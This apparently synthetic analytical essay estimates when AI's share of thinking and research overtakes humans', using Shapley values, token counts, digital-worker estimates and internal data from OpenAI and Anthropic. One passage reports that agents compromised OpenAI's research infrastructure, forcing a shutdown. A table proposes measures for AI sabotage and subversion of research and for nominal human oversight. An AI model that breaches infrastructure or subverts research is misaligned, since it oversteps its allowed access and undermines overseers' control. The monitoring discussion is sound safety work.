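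The AI's contribution to the same laboratory now depends on how it is measured. Removing all three copies loses 100, but removing one loses only 10. In a competitive market, each copy earns what the last one adds, so the three together earn 30. The Shapley rule gives them 37.5 if they count as separate parties and 50 if they count as one. If a fourth copy adds nothing, the competitive price falls to zero, and so does the AI's share on the value reading, even though the laboratory has more AI thinking than before and still could not do without it.

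Shapley's glove example is an extreme case of this. A pair of gloves is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. If there are one left-hand glove and eight right-hand ones, each owned by a different trader, competition would drive the price of a right-hand glove to zero, and the owner of the left-hand glove would take the whole dollar. The Shapley value gives that owner 89 cents and the other eight about 1.4 cents each. If AI thinking is abundant, like the right-hand gloves, and human approval, laboratory time or some other input is scarce, like the left-hand one, AI might do nearly all the thinking in a society and earn very little of the income. On the value reading, the crossing might then come late or not at all, or it might come and then reverse if spending on AI rose at first and later fell as the price collapsed.

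Shapley adds that sellers can raise a price by withholding goods, which makes prices still less reliable as a guide. If right-hand gloves outnumber left-hand ones by just one, the owners of right-hand gloves could persuade two of their number to leave the market. Right-hand gloves would then be the scarcer kind and their price would rise, although the traders could make one pair fewer. An AI company could similarly raise the value of AI thinking by restricting access to its best models and so supplying less of it. AI's share would then rise on the value reading but fall on the volume reading.

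Marginal value is the right measure for someone deciding whether to run another copy of an AI. Total value matters more for KMO's question, which is about all AI thinking taken together. But prices reflect only marginal value, and nobody has measured the total by withdrawing all AI from an economy.

### Comparing without a common scale

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject any comparison of this sort in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), writing that the question of whether humans or machines are more intelligent "does not compute". They take the Singularity in Vinge's sense, in which machines "surpass" humans, and object that this word assumes both are climbing the same ladder. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting in the world. An AI model has no body or needs and does not learn while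 it runs. It outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do.

This is a good objection to Vinge's definition, but it largely doesn't apply to KMO's. Identifying the crossing means comparing contributions to outcomes, which is possible even when the contributors are unlike. An agronomist can find out how much of a harvest would be lost without fertiliser and how much without farmers, though the two have no common scale of ability. Similarly, one can ask how many of a hospital's correct diagnoses depended on its AI system and how many on its doctors without deciding which is cleverer.

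The reply works for one kind of outcome at a time. For a whole society, the same problem arises with outcomes instead of intelligence, because someone has to add diagnoses to bridges and laws. Shapley made a similar requirement explicit when he noted that a single number can represent what a group achieves only if its members measure utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely, as with money. Where there is no such money, he introduced hypothetical exchange rates between the parties' utilities. Here, that would mean an exchange rate between, say, a new vaccine and a fairer electoral law, and people are unlikely to agree on one.

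The relative weight given to each field can determine whether the crossing has happened. Suppose that AI makes 80 per cent of the difference in software and 20 per cent in lawmaking. If the two fields matter equally, its overall share is 50 per cent. If software matters twice as much, the share is 60 per cent, and if lawmaking matters twice as much, it is 40 per cent. Dating a separate crossing for each field avoids the problem, but then the Singularity has no single date.

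Riemer and Peter make another point that is a bigger problem for the difference reading, although they don't direct it at that reading. They say that AI systems act only on goals that people give them, and that nothing happens inside the model without the prompt and the surrounding code. If they are right, AI alone achieves nothing, and AI as a single bloc can never have a Shapley share above one half while it needs a human to start it. Taken literally, this gives a lot of weight to very little human thought. Suppose a person gives an agent a broad goal in March, and the agent is still choosing and running its own experiments in June. Whether it achieved anything "alone" in April and May depends on whether removing human thinking also removes the instruction from March.

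## Counting machine output against human output

The volume reading compares only how much thinking people and machines each did, without settling who deserves credit for April and May. AI companies publish figures relevant to the machine side because they sell their models' work by the token. Nobody sells human thought that way, so every estimate has to convert one side into the other's units, and the published conversions differ by a factor of several hundred.

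### Words spoken and written

The simplest comparison counts words rather than measuring thought. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company generated about 100 billion words a day and that all people on Earth generated about 100 trillion, or about 12,000 words per person. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025) quotes the post, which gives no method for either number. By these figures, OpenAI's models produced about a thousandth as many words as humanity. Their output would match human output in about three years if it grew tenfold a year.

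The AI consultant Alan D. Thompson (2026) replaced these round numbers with a tally. He bases human output on a 2024 study of 2,197 people, who spoke about 13,000 words a day on average. He adds 3,000 words for typing and other writing, but cites no study for that figure. Multiplying 16,000 words by 1.33 tokens per word and by 8.3 billion people gives about 176 trillion tokens a day. A chart on the same page uses 20,000 words per person and shows a total of 213 trillion, but if machine output grows tenfold a year, the difference moves the crossing by only a month.

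Thompson totals the machine output that companies disclose and fills the gaps with estimates based on their revenue or stock of chips. He multiplies every company's output by ten for each future year. His projection of 600 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2026 implies about 60 trillion at the end of 2025. At that growth rate, machine output would reach the human total of 176 trillion tokens a day in a little under six months. He therefore projected that machines would overtake human speech and writing by June 2026, and that a single company would do so by January 2027.

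### Tokens read and tokens written

Whether the June projection held depends on the difference between tokens processed and tokens generated, which company announcements tend to leave unclear. A model processes the tokens it reads and writes, but generates only those it writes. A model that summarises a 300-page contract in one paragraph may process well over 100,000 tokens and generate 150. Only the 150 are comparable with Thompson's human total, since he does not count what people read or hear.

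Most companies report how many tokens their models process, a larger number than they generate. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 107 trillion a day, seven times as many as a year earlier.

China's national figure is larger and less certain. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's counts of 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion by late March 2026. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put daily usage above 500 trillion as of June. To reach that level, usage would have had to grow by over 250 per cent in three months, after growing by 40 per cent in the previous three. In November, 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026), a report on the website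 of China's national radio, still gave the March figure, which came from the launch of an official series of blue books.

Doubao, the model family from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, provides a rough check on the 500 trillion figure. It processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. Thompson puts its output at 15.75 trillion a day at the end of 2025, which by his method means it processed 63 trillion, or 63 per cent of the national total. If its share had stayed the same, China would have processed about 290 trillion tokens a day in June. For the 500 trillion to be right, the rest of the national total must have grown from 37 trillion to over 320 trillion in six months. That is possible in such a young market, but it is safer to treat 500 trillion as an upper estimate.

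World totals come mainly from the research publisher Exponential View. Its mid-2026 report, as summarised in Kostov's forum post *The State of the AI Economy*, put global volume above 30 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1,000 trillion a day. Thompson assumes that a model reads three tokens for every one it writes, so a quarter of this total would be output. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses higher ratios of input to output, with 8 to 1 for general use, 25 to 1 for typical coding agents and 128 to 1 for agents with very long sessions.

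The right-hand column of the table shows how long output would take to reach Thompson's 176 trillion if it grew fourfold a year. This rate comes from Google's service for outside developers, which processed 16 billion tokens a minute in April 2026, according to Thompson's log, and 32 billion by the third-quarter earnings call, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. Doubling in six months amounts to fourfold growth in a year, well short of the tenfold growth Thompson assumed.

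| Tokens read per token written | Output per day, mid-2026 | Compared with human words | Wait at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 trillion | 142% | Already passed |
| 8 | 111 trillion | 63% | 4 months |
| 25 | 38 trillion | 22% | 13 months |
| 128 | 8 trillion | 4% | 27 months |

Thompson's projection holds only if models read fewer than about 4.7 tokens for each one they write. The best evidence on real use suggests a higher ratio. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The average request in that data contained about 6,000 tokens and the average answer about 800. At that ratio, machine output had not overtaken human speech and writing by June but probably did before the end of 2026.

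Agents could push the date back. They reread their context at every step, so a shift from chat to agents raises the number of tokens read for each token written. The number of tokens processed can then grow much faster than the number generated, which makes headlines about tokens processed an increasingly poor guide to how many are generated.

### Adding silent thought

Thompson's comparison is also lopsided because it counts thinking for machines but not for humans. His machine total includes models' hidden reasoning, which he estimates multiplies the tokens per query by 10 to 40. If a mathematician thinks all morning and then writes one line, only the line counts towards the human total, whereas a model's reasoning would be counted along with its answer.

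Epoch AI included human thought in an October 2025 estimate by assuming that people think at about 380 words a minute. That is about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, in an eight-hour working day. Thompson estimates that the average person speaks and writes about 21,000 tokens a day, so counting thought raises the human total about elevenfold, to roughly 2 quadrillion tokens a day for the world's population. The highest machine figure in the table is an eighth of that. Counting thought delays the crossing by about a year if machine output grows tenfold a year, and by about a year and nine months if it grows fourfold.

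The elevenfold increase depends on some arbitrary choices. It counts only eight hours of a person's day, but people are awake for about 16, and counting all of them would double the figure. Much thinking also happens without words, so there is no obvious word rate for an engineer picturing how a hinge will move.

The human total also depends on whose thinking is counted, and a count of consequential work has no reason to include young children. If only the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers are counted, their thinking at work comes to 240 trillion tokens a day. This is about a third above Thompson's human total, because adding thought and excluding most people nearly cancel out. On this count, machines were slightly ahead in mid-2026 at his ratio of 3 to 1 and well behind at 8 to 1. But this comparison favors machines, because it limits the human side to relevant work while counting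 all machine output, including recipes and birthday poems.

Gilmore's 2024 estimate compares machine and human output in "thought-hours", which express machine output as hours of human thinking. Gilmore concluded that humans were far ahead, but mistakenly converted a machine speed of 3,269 tokens a second into 196,140 tokens an hour, which is the number for a minute. The hourly figure is 11.8 million. Correcting the error raises the AI total 60-fold, from about 87 billion thought-hours to 5.2 trillion. The human total is 1.9 trillion, so the corrected estimate puts AI ahead.

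The corrected result is hard to believe, however. At Epoch AI's thinking speed, the 100 billion words a day that Altman reported for OpenAI in 2024 equal the daily thinking of about 550,000 workers. Even if the rest of the industry had produced ten times as much, AI's total would still have been far below that of the world's knowledge workers. Gilmore's other assumptions must therefore favor AI, and the slip happened to hide this.

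### Digital workers

Epoch AI converted thought into tokens to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It began by estimating, in two ways, how many tokens GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, generated in a day. The first estimate was based on computing power. OpenAI appeared to have the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ calculations a day. At 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, that gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and Epoch AI added a quarter for outside developers, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

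Epoch AI found this plausible because Google's models handled about 35 trillion tokens a day. But Google's figure is for tokens processed, and at a ratio of 8 input tokens to 1 output token, only 4 trillion would be output. The allowance for developers may also be too high. The venture capital firm a16z put developers' use of OpenAI's models at 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If that includes the tokens the models read, the models probably generated only 1 or 2 trillion, compared with the 4 trillion that Epoch AI added. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the next step, deciding how many tokens equal a worker's output.

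One of the three conversions Epoch AI considered divides 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 that a person thinks in a working day, which gives about 80 million workers. This treats a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token of human thought.

The next conversion avoids that assumption by using results from METR, an organisation that times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens are equivalent to a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

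Some earlier writers instead divided the stock of computing power by the power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, OpenAI's hardware equals only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI mentioned this result only for comparison and described it as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though the true factor is 70. The figure of 100,000 assumes that each worker thinks for 24 hours a day. With an eight-hour day, it rises to about 350,000.

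Epoch AI used the first two conversions to estimate a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It called the calculation speculative and applied it only to tasks that AI could already do.

The next table applies the growth rates and formula from the discussion of gradual change to these figures. It shows how many years after October 2025 OpenAI's digital workers would match human knowledge workers in number, if the human total starts at a billion and grows by 4 per cent a year.

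| Basis | Digital workers | Years at 25-fold growth | Years at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 80 million | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 24 million | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI's median | 7 million | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 2.4 million | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Brain calculations | 100,000 | 2.9 | 6.2 |

The choice of conversion moves the date by about two years at the faster rate and by four and a half at the slower one. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is almost as wide, running from the summer of 2026 to the beginning of 2031 at 4.6-fold growth. These dates are for one company, and the whole industry would reach parity sooner. They also describe parity only on the tasks AI can do, so the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model still applies.

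A blog essay from early 2026, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, calculates that the world's inference chips could run 6.8 million digital employees at once. It defines a digital employee as an agent that generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million tokens per working day. The estimate doesn't confirm Epoch AI's similar median of about 7 million, because Epoch AI's figure is for OpenAI alone. The essay's two other methods, from revenue and electricity, give about 8 million and 15 million.

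If the same hardware ran all 168 hours of the week, it would do the work of about 29 million such employees. The essay also suggests that an agent could produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person, in which case 6.8 million agents would already match the output of 68 to 680 million people on those tasks. Its projection of parity with a billion knowledge workers in 2030 does not include this multiplier.

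The date also depends on an unusual assumption about growth. The essay predicts that developers will use all efficiency gains to make models more capable until 2027, so the number of digital employees will not even double that year. After that, it expects developers to run far more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse made the opposite assumption when they put growth at 25-fold. A count of workers can therefore stagnate in a year when models get much better and jump in a year when they only get cheaper.

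### What the chips could run

Counting chips avoids guessing how much people use them, but it measures only what the machines could do. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (October 2026), Li and Bye estimated for Epoch AI how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest component of these chips, so they used its projected shipments to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiplied that number by how many agents one GB300 can run at once.

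With the most capable models of 2026, these chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, if they ran day and night. That is 1.4 to 7 times the hours of the United States' roughly 100 million knowledge workers, but only 14 to 70 per cent of the hours of the world's roughly 1 billion. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents at once and match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. Whether the chips of 2027 could supply more hours than the world's knowledge workers therefore depends on which models one counts as equivalent to a human worker.

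The number of agents per chip varies with the hardware too. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reported benchmark results in which a GB300 could run 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 only 1.4. An estimate that counts chips without accounting for their age could be wrong by a factor of about 40.

A count of machine output could also mislead if it ignores how much the agents read. Epoch AI's May report covered the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Running a large open model, these chips could generate 500 million tokens a second when each request was very long and 20 billion when it was short. That is 43 trillion to 1,700 trillion tokens a day, or between a quarter and ten times as much as all human speech and writing.

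Capacity also limits growth. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about tenfold, and expected a shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. With capacity growing at these rates, token output can keep growing tenfold a year only while companies fill idle chips or move work to smaller models, whose tokens usually contain less thought. This makes 4.6 a better guide than ten to how fast machine thinking can grow over several years, although it leaves out any improvement in the models.

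Li and Bye worry that AI companies will have more computing power than customers will pay to use. If only a fifth of the computing power they project were set aside for paying customers, the companies would have to earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year at 2026 prices to use that fifth fully. The companies' revenues were growing fivefold a year, which would take them to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On that trend, customers would use between 19 and 38 per cent of the capacity meant for them. Lower prices would attract more use, and laboratories could use spare chips for their own research. Still, an estimate of what the hardware could do in 2027 might be several times what it actually does, whereas the two were probably close in 2026, when computing power was short.

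### What the counts leave out

Even a perfect record of use would not show whether the work was any good. In Li and Bye's count, an agent that works for eight hours adds eight hours, whether or not anyone can use the result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Work below that standard can still be valuable, but an hour of it should count for less than an employee's hour.

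Token counts are no better as a measure of quality. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that Google's totals mostly reflect computing effort, and cited an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. The count for the same requests would therefore rise about 17-fold, but the answers would probably not be 17 times as useful. Token counts can also understate a machine's productivity, as in translation, where Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill.

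Duplication also distorts the totals. If a laboratory runs 100 agents on one problem and keeps the best answer, the count includes the tokens for all 100 answers, though only one contributes to progress. According to Interconnects, Google probably generates some of its search summaries once and shows each of them to thousands of people. Such a summary adds a few hundred tokens to the count, however many readers act on it. Counts of human output have the same problem, since a lecture adds the same number of words whether five students attend or 500.

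None of these corrections accounts for how consequential the output is. If one in 100 human tokens feeds into a decision about research, finance or government, but only one in 1,000 machine tokens does, a raw count overstates AI's consequential output relative to humans' by a factor of ten. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the real crossing then comes about a year and a half after the apparent one. These fractions are invented, because the companies that publish token totals do not publish what share of them influenced anything. The machine fraction is also unlikely to stay constant. If organisations use AI first where mistakes do little harm and only later for decisions that matter, AI's share of consequential work could stay low while its share of tokens climbs, and then rise quickly in a year of ordinary token growth.

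## Records of AI use inside AI companies

AI companies publish little about what customers achieve with their tokens, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish a lot about how their own staff use AI. These staff do AI research, where a crossing would probably come first. Much of their work is writing code, which a computer can often test within minutes. They know the models well and can use them before anyone else, and their employers have a motive to automate the work because it produces better models.

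*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that other organisations used agents in June 2026 much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025. They were therefore at most a year behind in adopting the tool, but they could take longer to hand over important decisions.

### Agents in place of chatbots

Johnston and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the text, measured in output tokens, that Codex and ChatGPT wrote for OpenAI's employees. This shows that agents have replaced chatbots at OpenAI, but it does not measure how much of the company's thinking AI does, because the figure excludes the work employees did themselves.

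Even that change is smaller for a typical employee, because the heaviest users dominate the total. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex produced just over 85 per cent of the average OpenAI worker's output tokens. The gap between the total and the average was much wider among engineers at other organisations, where Codex produced 88 per cent of all output tokens but 27 per cent of the average engineer's. A few people running agents can generate most of a firm's tokens while their colleagues work much as before.

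Token use also grew far faster than anyone's achievements could have. The median OpenAI researcher used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median lawyer used 13 times as many. Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out that output tokens are not the same as completed work or economic value.

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long the tasks people give to Codex would take an experienced human. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent in May 2026. For requests estimated to take more than an hour, the share rose from 35 to 70 per cent. The users were a random 0.1 per cent of people with personal accounts who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, rather than OpenAI's staff.

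This measure is the share of active users in the sample who made at least one long request, so it can rise simply because people use Codex more often. If one request in a hundred asks for eight hours of work, someone who makes two requests a month has a 2 per cent chance of making a long one, and someone who makes 30 has a 26 per cent chance. The measure also counts long requests whether or not Codex completed them.

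The lengths are estimates by a language model, and OpenAI describes them as "directional rather than exact". METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tested a similar method and found that a model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones. The test had only 34 samples, but an error of that size would not explain a twelvefold rise unless the error had changed over time.

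### Three agent-days for every human day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours than its people worked. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, AI would have done 76 per cent of the work in mid-August (3.1 / 4.1), and the crossing in OpenAI's research would have come around June.

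Nobody has established how much an agent's hour is worth compared with a human hour. AI's share in August was below one half only if an agent's hour was worth less than 32 per cent of a human one, which is quite possible. Johnston and colleagues counted pauses of up to 30 minutes between a model's responses as running time, for instance while another program finished. If OpenAI used the same method in September, it credited an agent that waited 20 minutes for a test result with 20 minutes of work. But an agent can sometimes do in an hour what would take a person several days.

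Use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used over $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Fortune (2026) concluded that a few people were comfortable running many agents, while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly". "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

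OpenAI also sorted its agents' output tokens by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Planning would be a small fraction even if agents did all of it, because choosing between two experiments takes far fewer words than coding either of them. The token counts also can't show AI's share of all planning, because most human planning leaves no tokens to count.

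Data on human interventions are better evidence of what people contribute. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

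By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It states that people remain responsible for setting priorities, choosing which findings to follow up, and deciding when to expand, halt or release a system. It gives no data on how often these people reject an agent's recommendation. Such data would help to show whether their control is real or nominal.

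One episode shows human decisions changing what happened. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and the computing power going into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell sharply. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. The computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in a week, but the work researchers moved to other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI could stop a particular line of work, but doing so had much less effect on the total computing power in use.

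### Lines of code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its main codebase. This figure is the share of all merged lines that its tracking system attributes to Claude. Other software generated some of the merged lines automatically, so people wrote less than the remaining 20 per cent. Higher estimates by the company's leaders also include scripts and experimental code. For example, Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* quotes its finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying "90%-plus".

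Other companies publish similar shares with different denominators. Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, which engineers then have to approve. Snap's figure is 65 per cent of new code, while Chime's is 84 per cent of the code it ships, up from 29 per cent four months earlier. Thubron warns that such numbers are not always comparable. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

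Research involves a lot of thinking that produces no code, and Claude's share of the code doesn't measure it. If a researcher spends a week working out why a training run keeps failing and then asks Claude to change three lines, all three count as Claude's. The 80 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about who decides what the code should do. Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals.

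Anthropic also measures output per person. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The total includes code written by Claude but is divided only by the number of people, so the figure would rise even if the engineers contributed nothing more than before. In an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said its researchers produce "almost 10 times" as much code as in its first four years (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*).

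Clark does not say how he measured this. If he used the same method, growth has slowed. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. In October it was still below ten times.

Some of the extra code comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured by volume, this counts as four years of human work, but it was probably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's salary, since the company might otherwise have hired someone to do it.

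### What eight times the code is worth

Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated how much more research an Anthropic researcher produces with eight times the code. The simplest version of the model is

Y = C^β × O^(1 − β),

where Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be one half. If C rises eightfold and O stays the same, Y rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The other half of the work holds the total back.

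The true gain could be smaller. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this reduces the factor to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code may also be wordier. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI, although the uncertainty was large. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold, and the gain in research is about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

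Anthropic's researchers gave a higher figure in March, when the median estimate among 130 of them was that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, but it could still be higher than Kwa's model implies, because the model assumes that AI helps only with code.

A company's progress depends on computing power as well as on its researchers, so when researchers speed up, progress speeds up by less. Using a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

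The difference reading can convert these gains into an AI share. Suppose that a researcher produces 1 unit without AI and 2.5 with it, and that AI alone produces nothing. Under the Shapley rule, the AI's share is 0.75 of the 2.5 units, or 30 per cent. If researchers really were eight times as productive, it would be 44 per cent. For a speed-up of m, the share is (m − 1) / 2m, which never reaches one half. The crossing on this reading therefore requires AI systems that can do research without people, however much AI speeds people up.

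### Fourteen proposed measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 measures that would show more fully how far companies have automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it.

| Category | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks; scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing needed for a given performance |
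| Survey | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisational | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing is divided between activities; computing's share of research spending; the actions AI may take without approval |

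The experimental measures mostly concern what AI can do in controlled tests, and the others concern what happens inside a company. The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to KMO's question. It would cover, for example, whether staff adopted an AI recommendation about a training run without significant changes. Chan and colleagues note that the answers would be subjective and that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

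Two of the other measures, capital share and time allocation, seem suited to detecting a crossing. Capital share is the fraction of all research spending, including salaries, that goes to computing. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, but AI companies also need computing for training and experiments, which can hide the change.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers, $3.8 billion on computing for training and experiments, and $0.2 billion on running agents for its researchers. Its capital share is 80 per cent. If spending on agents rises fivefold, to match salaries, the capital share rises only to 83 per cent. If the company instead doubles its budget for training and experiments while its researchers' use of agents stays the same, the share rises to 89 per cent. The smaller rise would matter more, because it comes from greater use of agents.

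Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining capital share with the measure of how companies divide their computing between activities. Spending on agents could then be compared with salaries alone. In the example, agents' share of this combined spending rises from 17 to 50 per cent, which is a crossing on the value reading. OpenAI's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. If we assume, for illustration, that a researcher costs $4,000 per working day, agents account for 13 per cent of the combined cost for the median researcher and 64 per cent at the 90th percentile.

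Even this narrower share could lag behind the amount of work AI does, because token prices keep falling and salaries could rise. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because the remaining human tasks delay the rest of the work. The share might then climb slowly while AI took over most of the work, and jump only when companies no longer needed the people.

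To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what they do on their screens. It would separate the research itself, such as writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, from dealing with AI, such as instructing agents and reviewing their work. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each activity.

As a crossing approached, time would move from the first group to the second. Later changes are harder to predict. Review time might fall again because agents made fewer mistakes, or because people had stopped checking properly and had control in name only. Defect records could help distinguish these cases, since defects would probably become more common if people were missing them. Screen software also can't record the thinking researchers do away from their screens, which may include some of the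 most consequential work.

Time records would also show how Anthropic's engineers came to merge eight times as much code. In one version of Kwa's model, AI makes coding 23 times as fast, and researchers cut the share of their time spent coding from half to 17 per cent, moving to work that AI cannot yet do. In another, AI makes coding about five times as fast, and researchers raise that share to 83 per cent, leaving less time for other work. The gain in research is nearly the same in both versions, at 2.8-fold and 2.9-fold respectively.

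Chan and colleagues warn that none of the measures is proportional to progress. A company might automate nearly everything and still have to wait for people to set the direction of research. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. AI's share on the difference reading could also jump then.

### A list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) begins by criticising forecasters for extrapolating whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of coding tasks. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its tasks are too broad to describe AI R&D in useful detail. The first task listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could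 describe almost everything they do.

Epoch AI drew up a list of over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into these groups. Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 for no use to 5 for work with little or no human involvement. A rating of 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a rating of 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

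The fraction of tasks rated 4 or 5 would be a better guide to research contribution than tokens or lines of code, because a decision counts as a task even if it takes only one sentence. But a simple count gives every task the same weight, so the result depends on how finely Epoch AI divides the work. If AI leads on 30 of 60 tasks, its share is 50 per cent. Splitting one of the other tasks into five reduces this to 47 per cent, though nobody's work has changed. Epoch AI deliberately made finer distinctions where a task requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, so a count would give these tasks extra weight. That weight would reflect a judgement about importance rather than a measurement, though it may be reasonable because these tasks are probably among the most consequential.

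The ratings are also Epoch AI's own opinions, and the list could become outdated. For instance, AI systems may not need to write each other memos. Epoch AI adds that AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all. AI could then do most of the research and still score low on the list.

### Who publishes the figures

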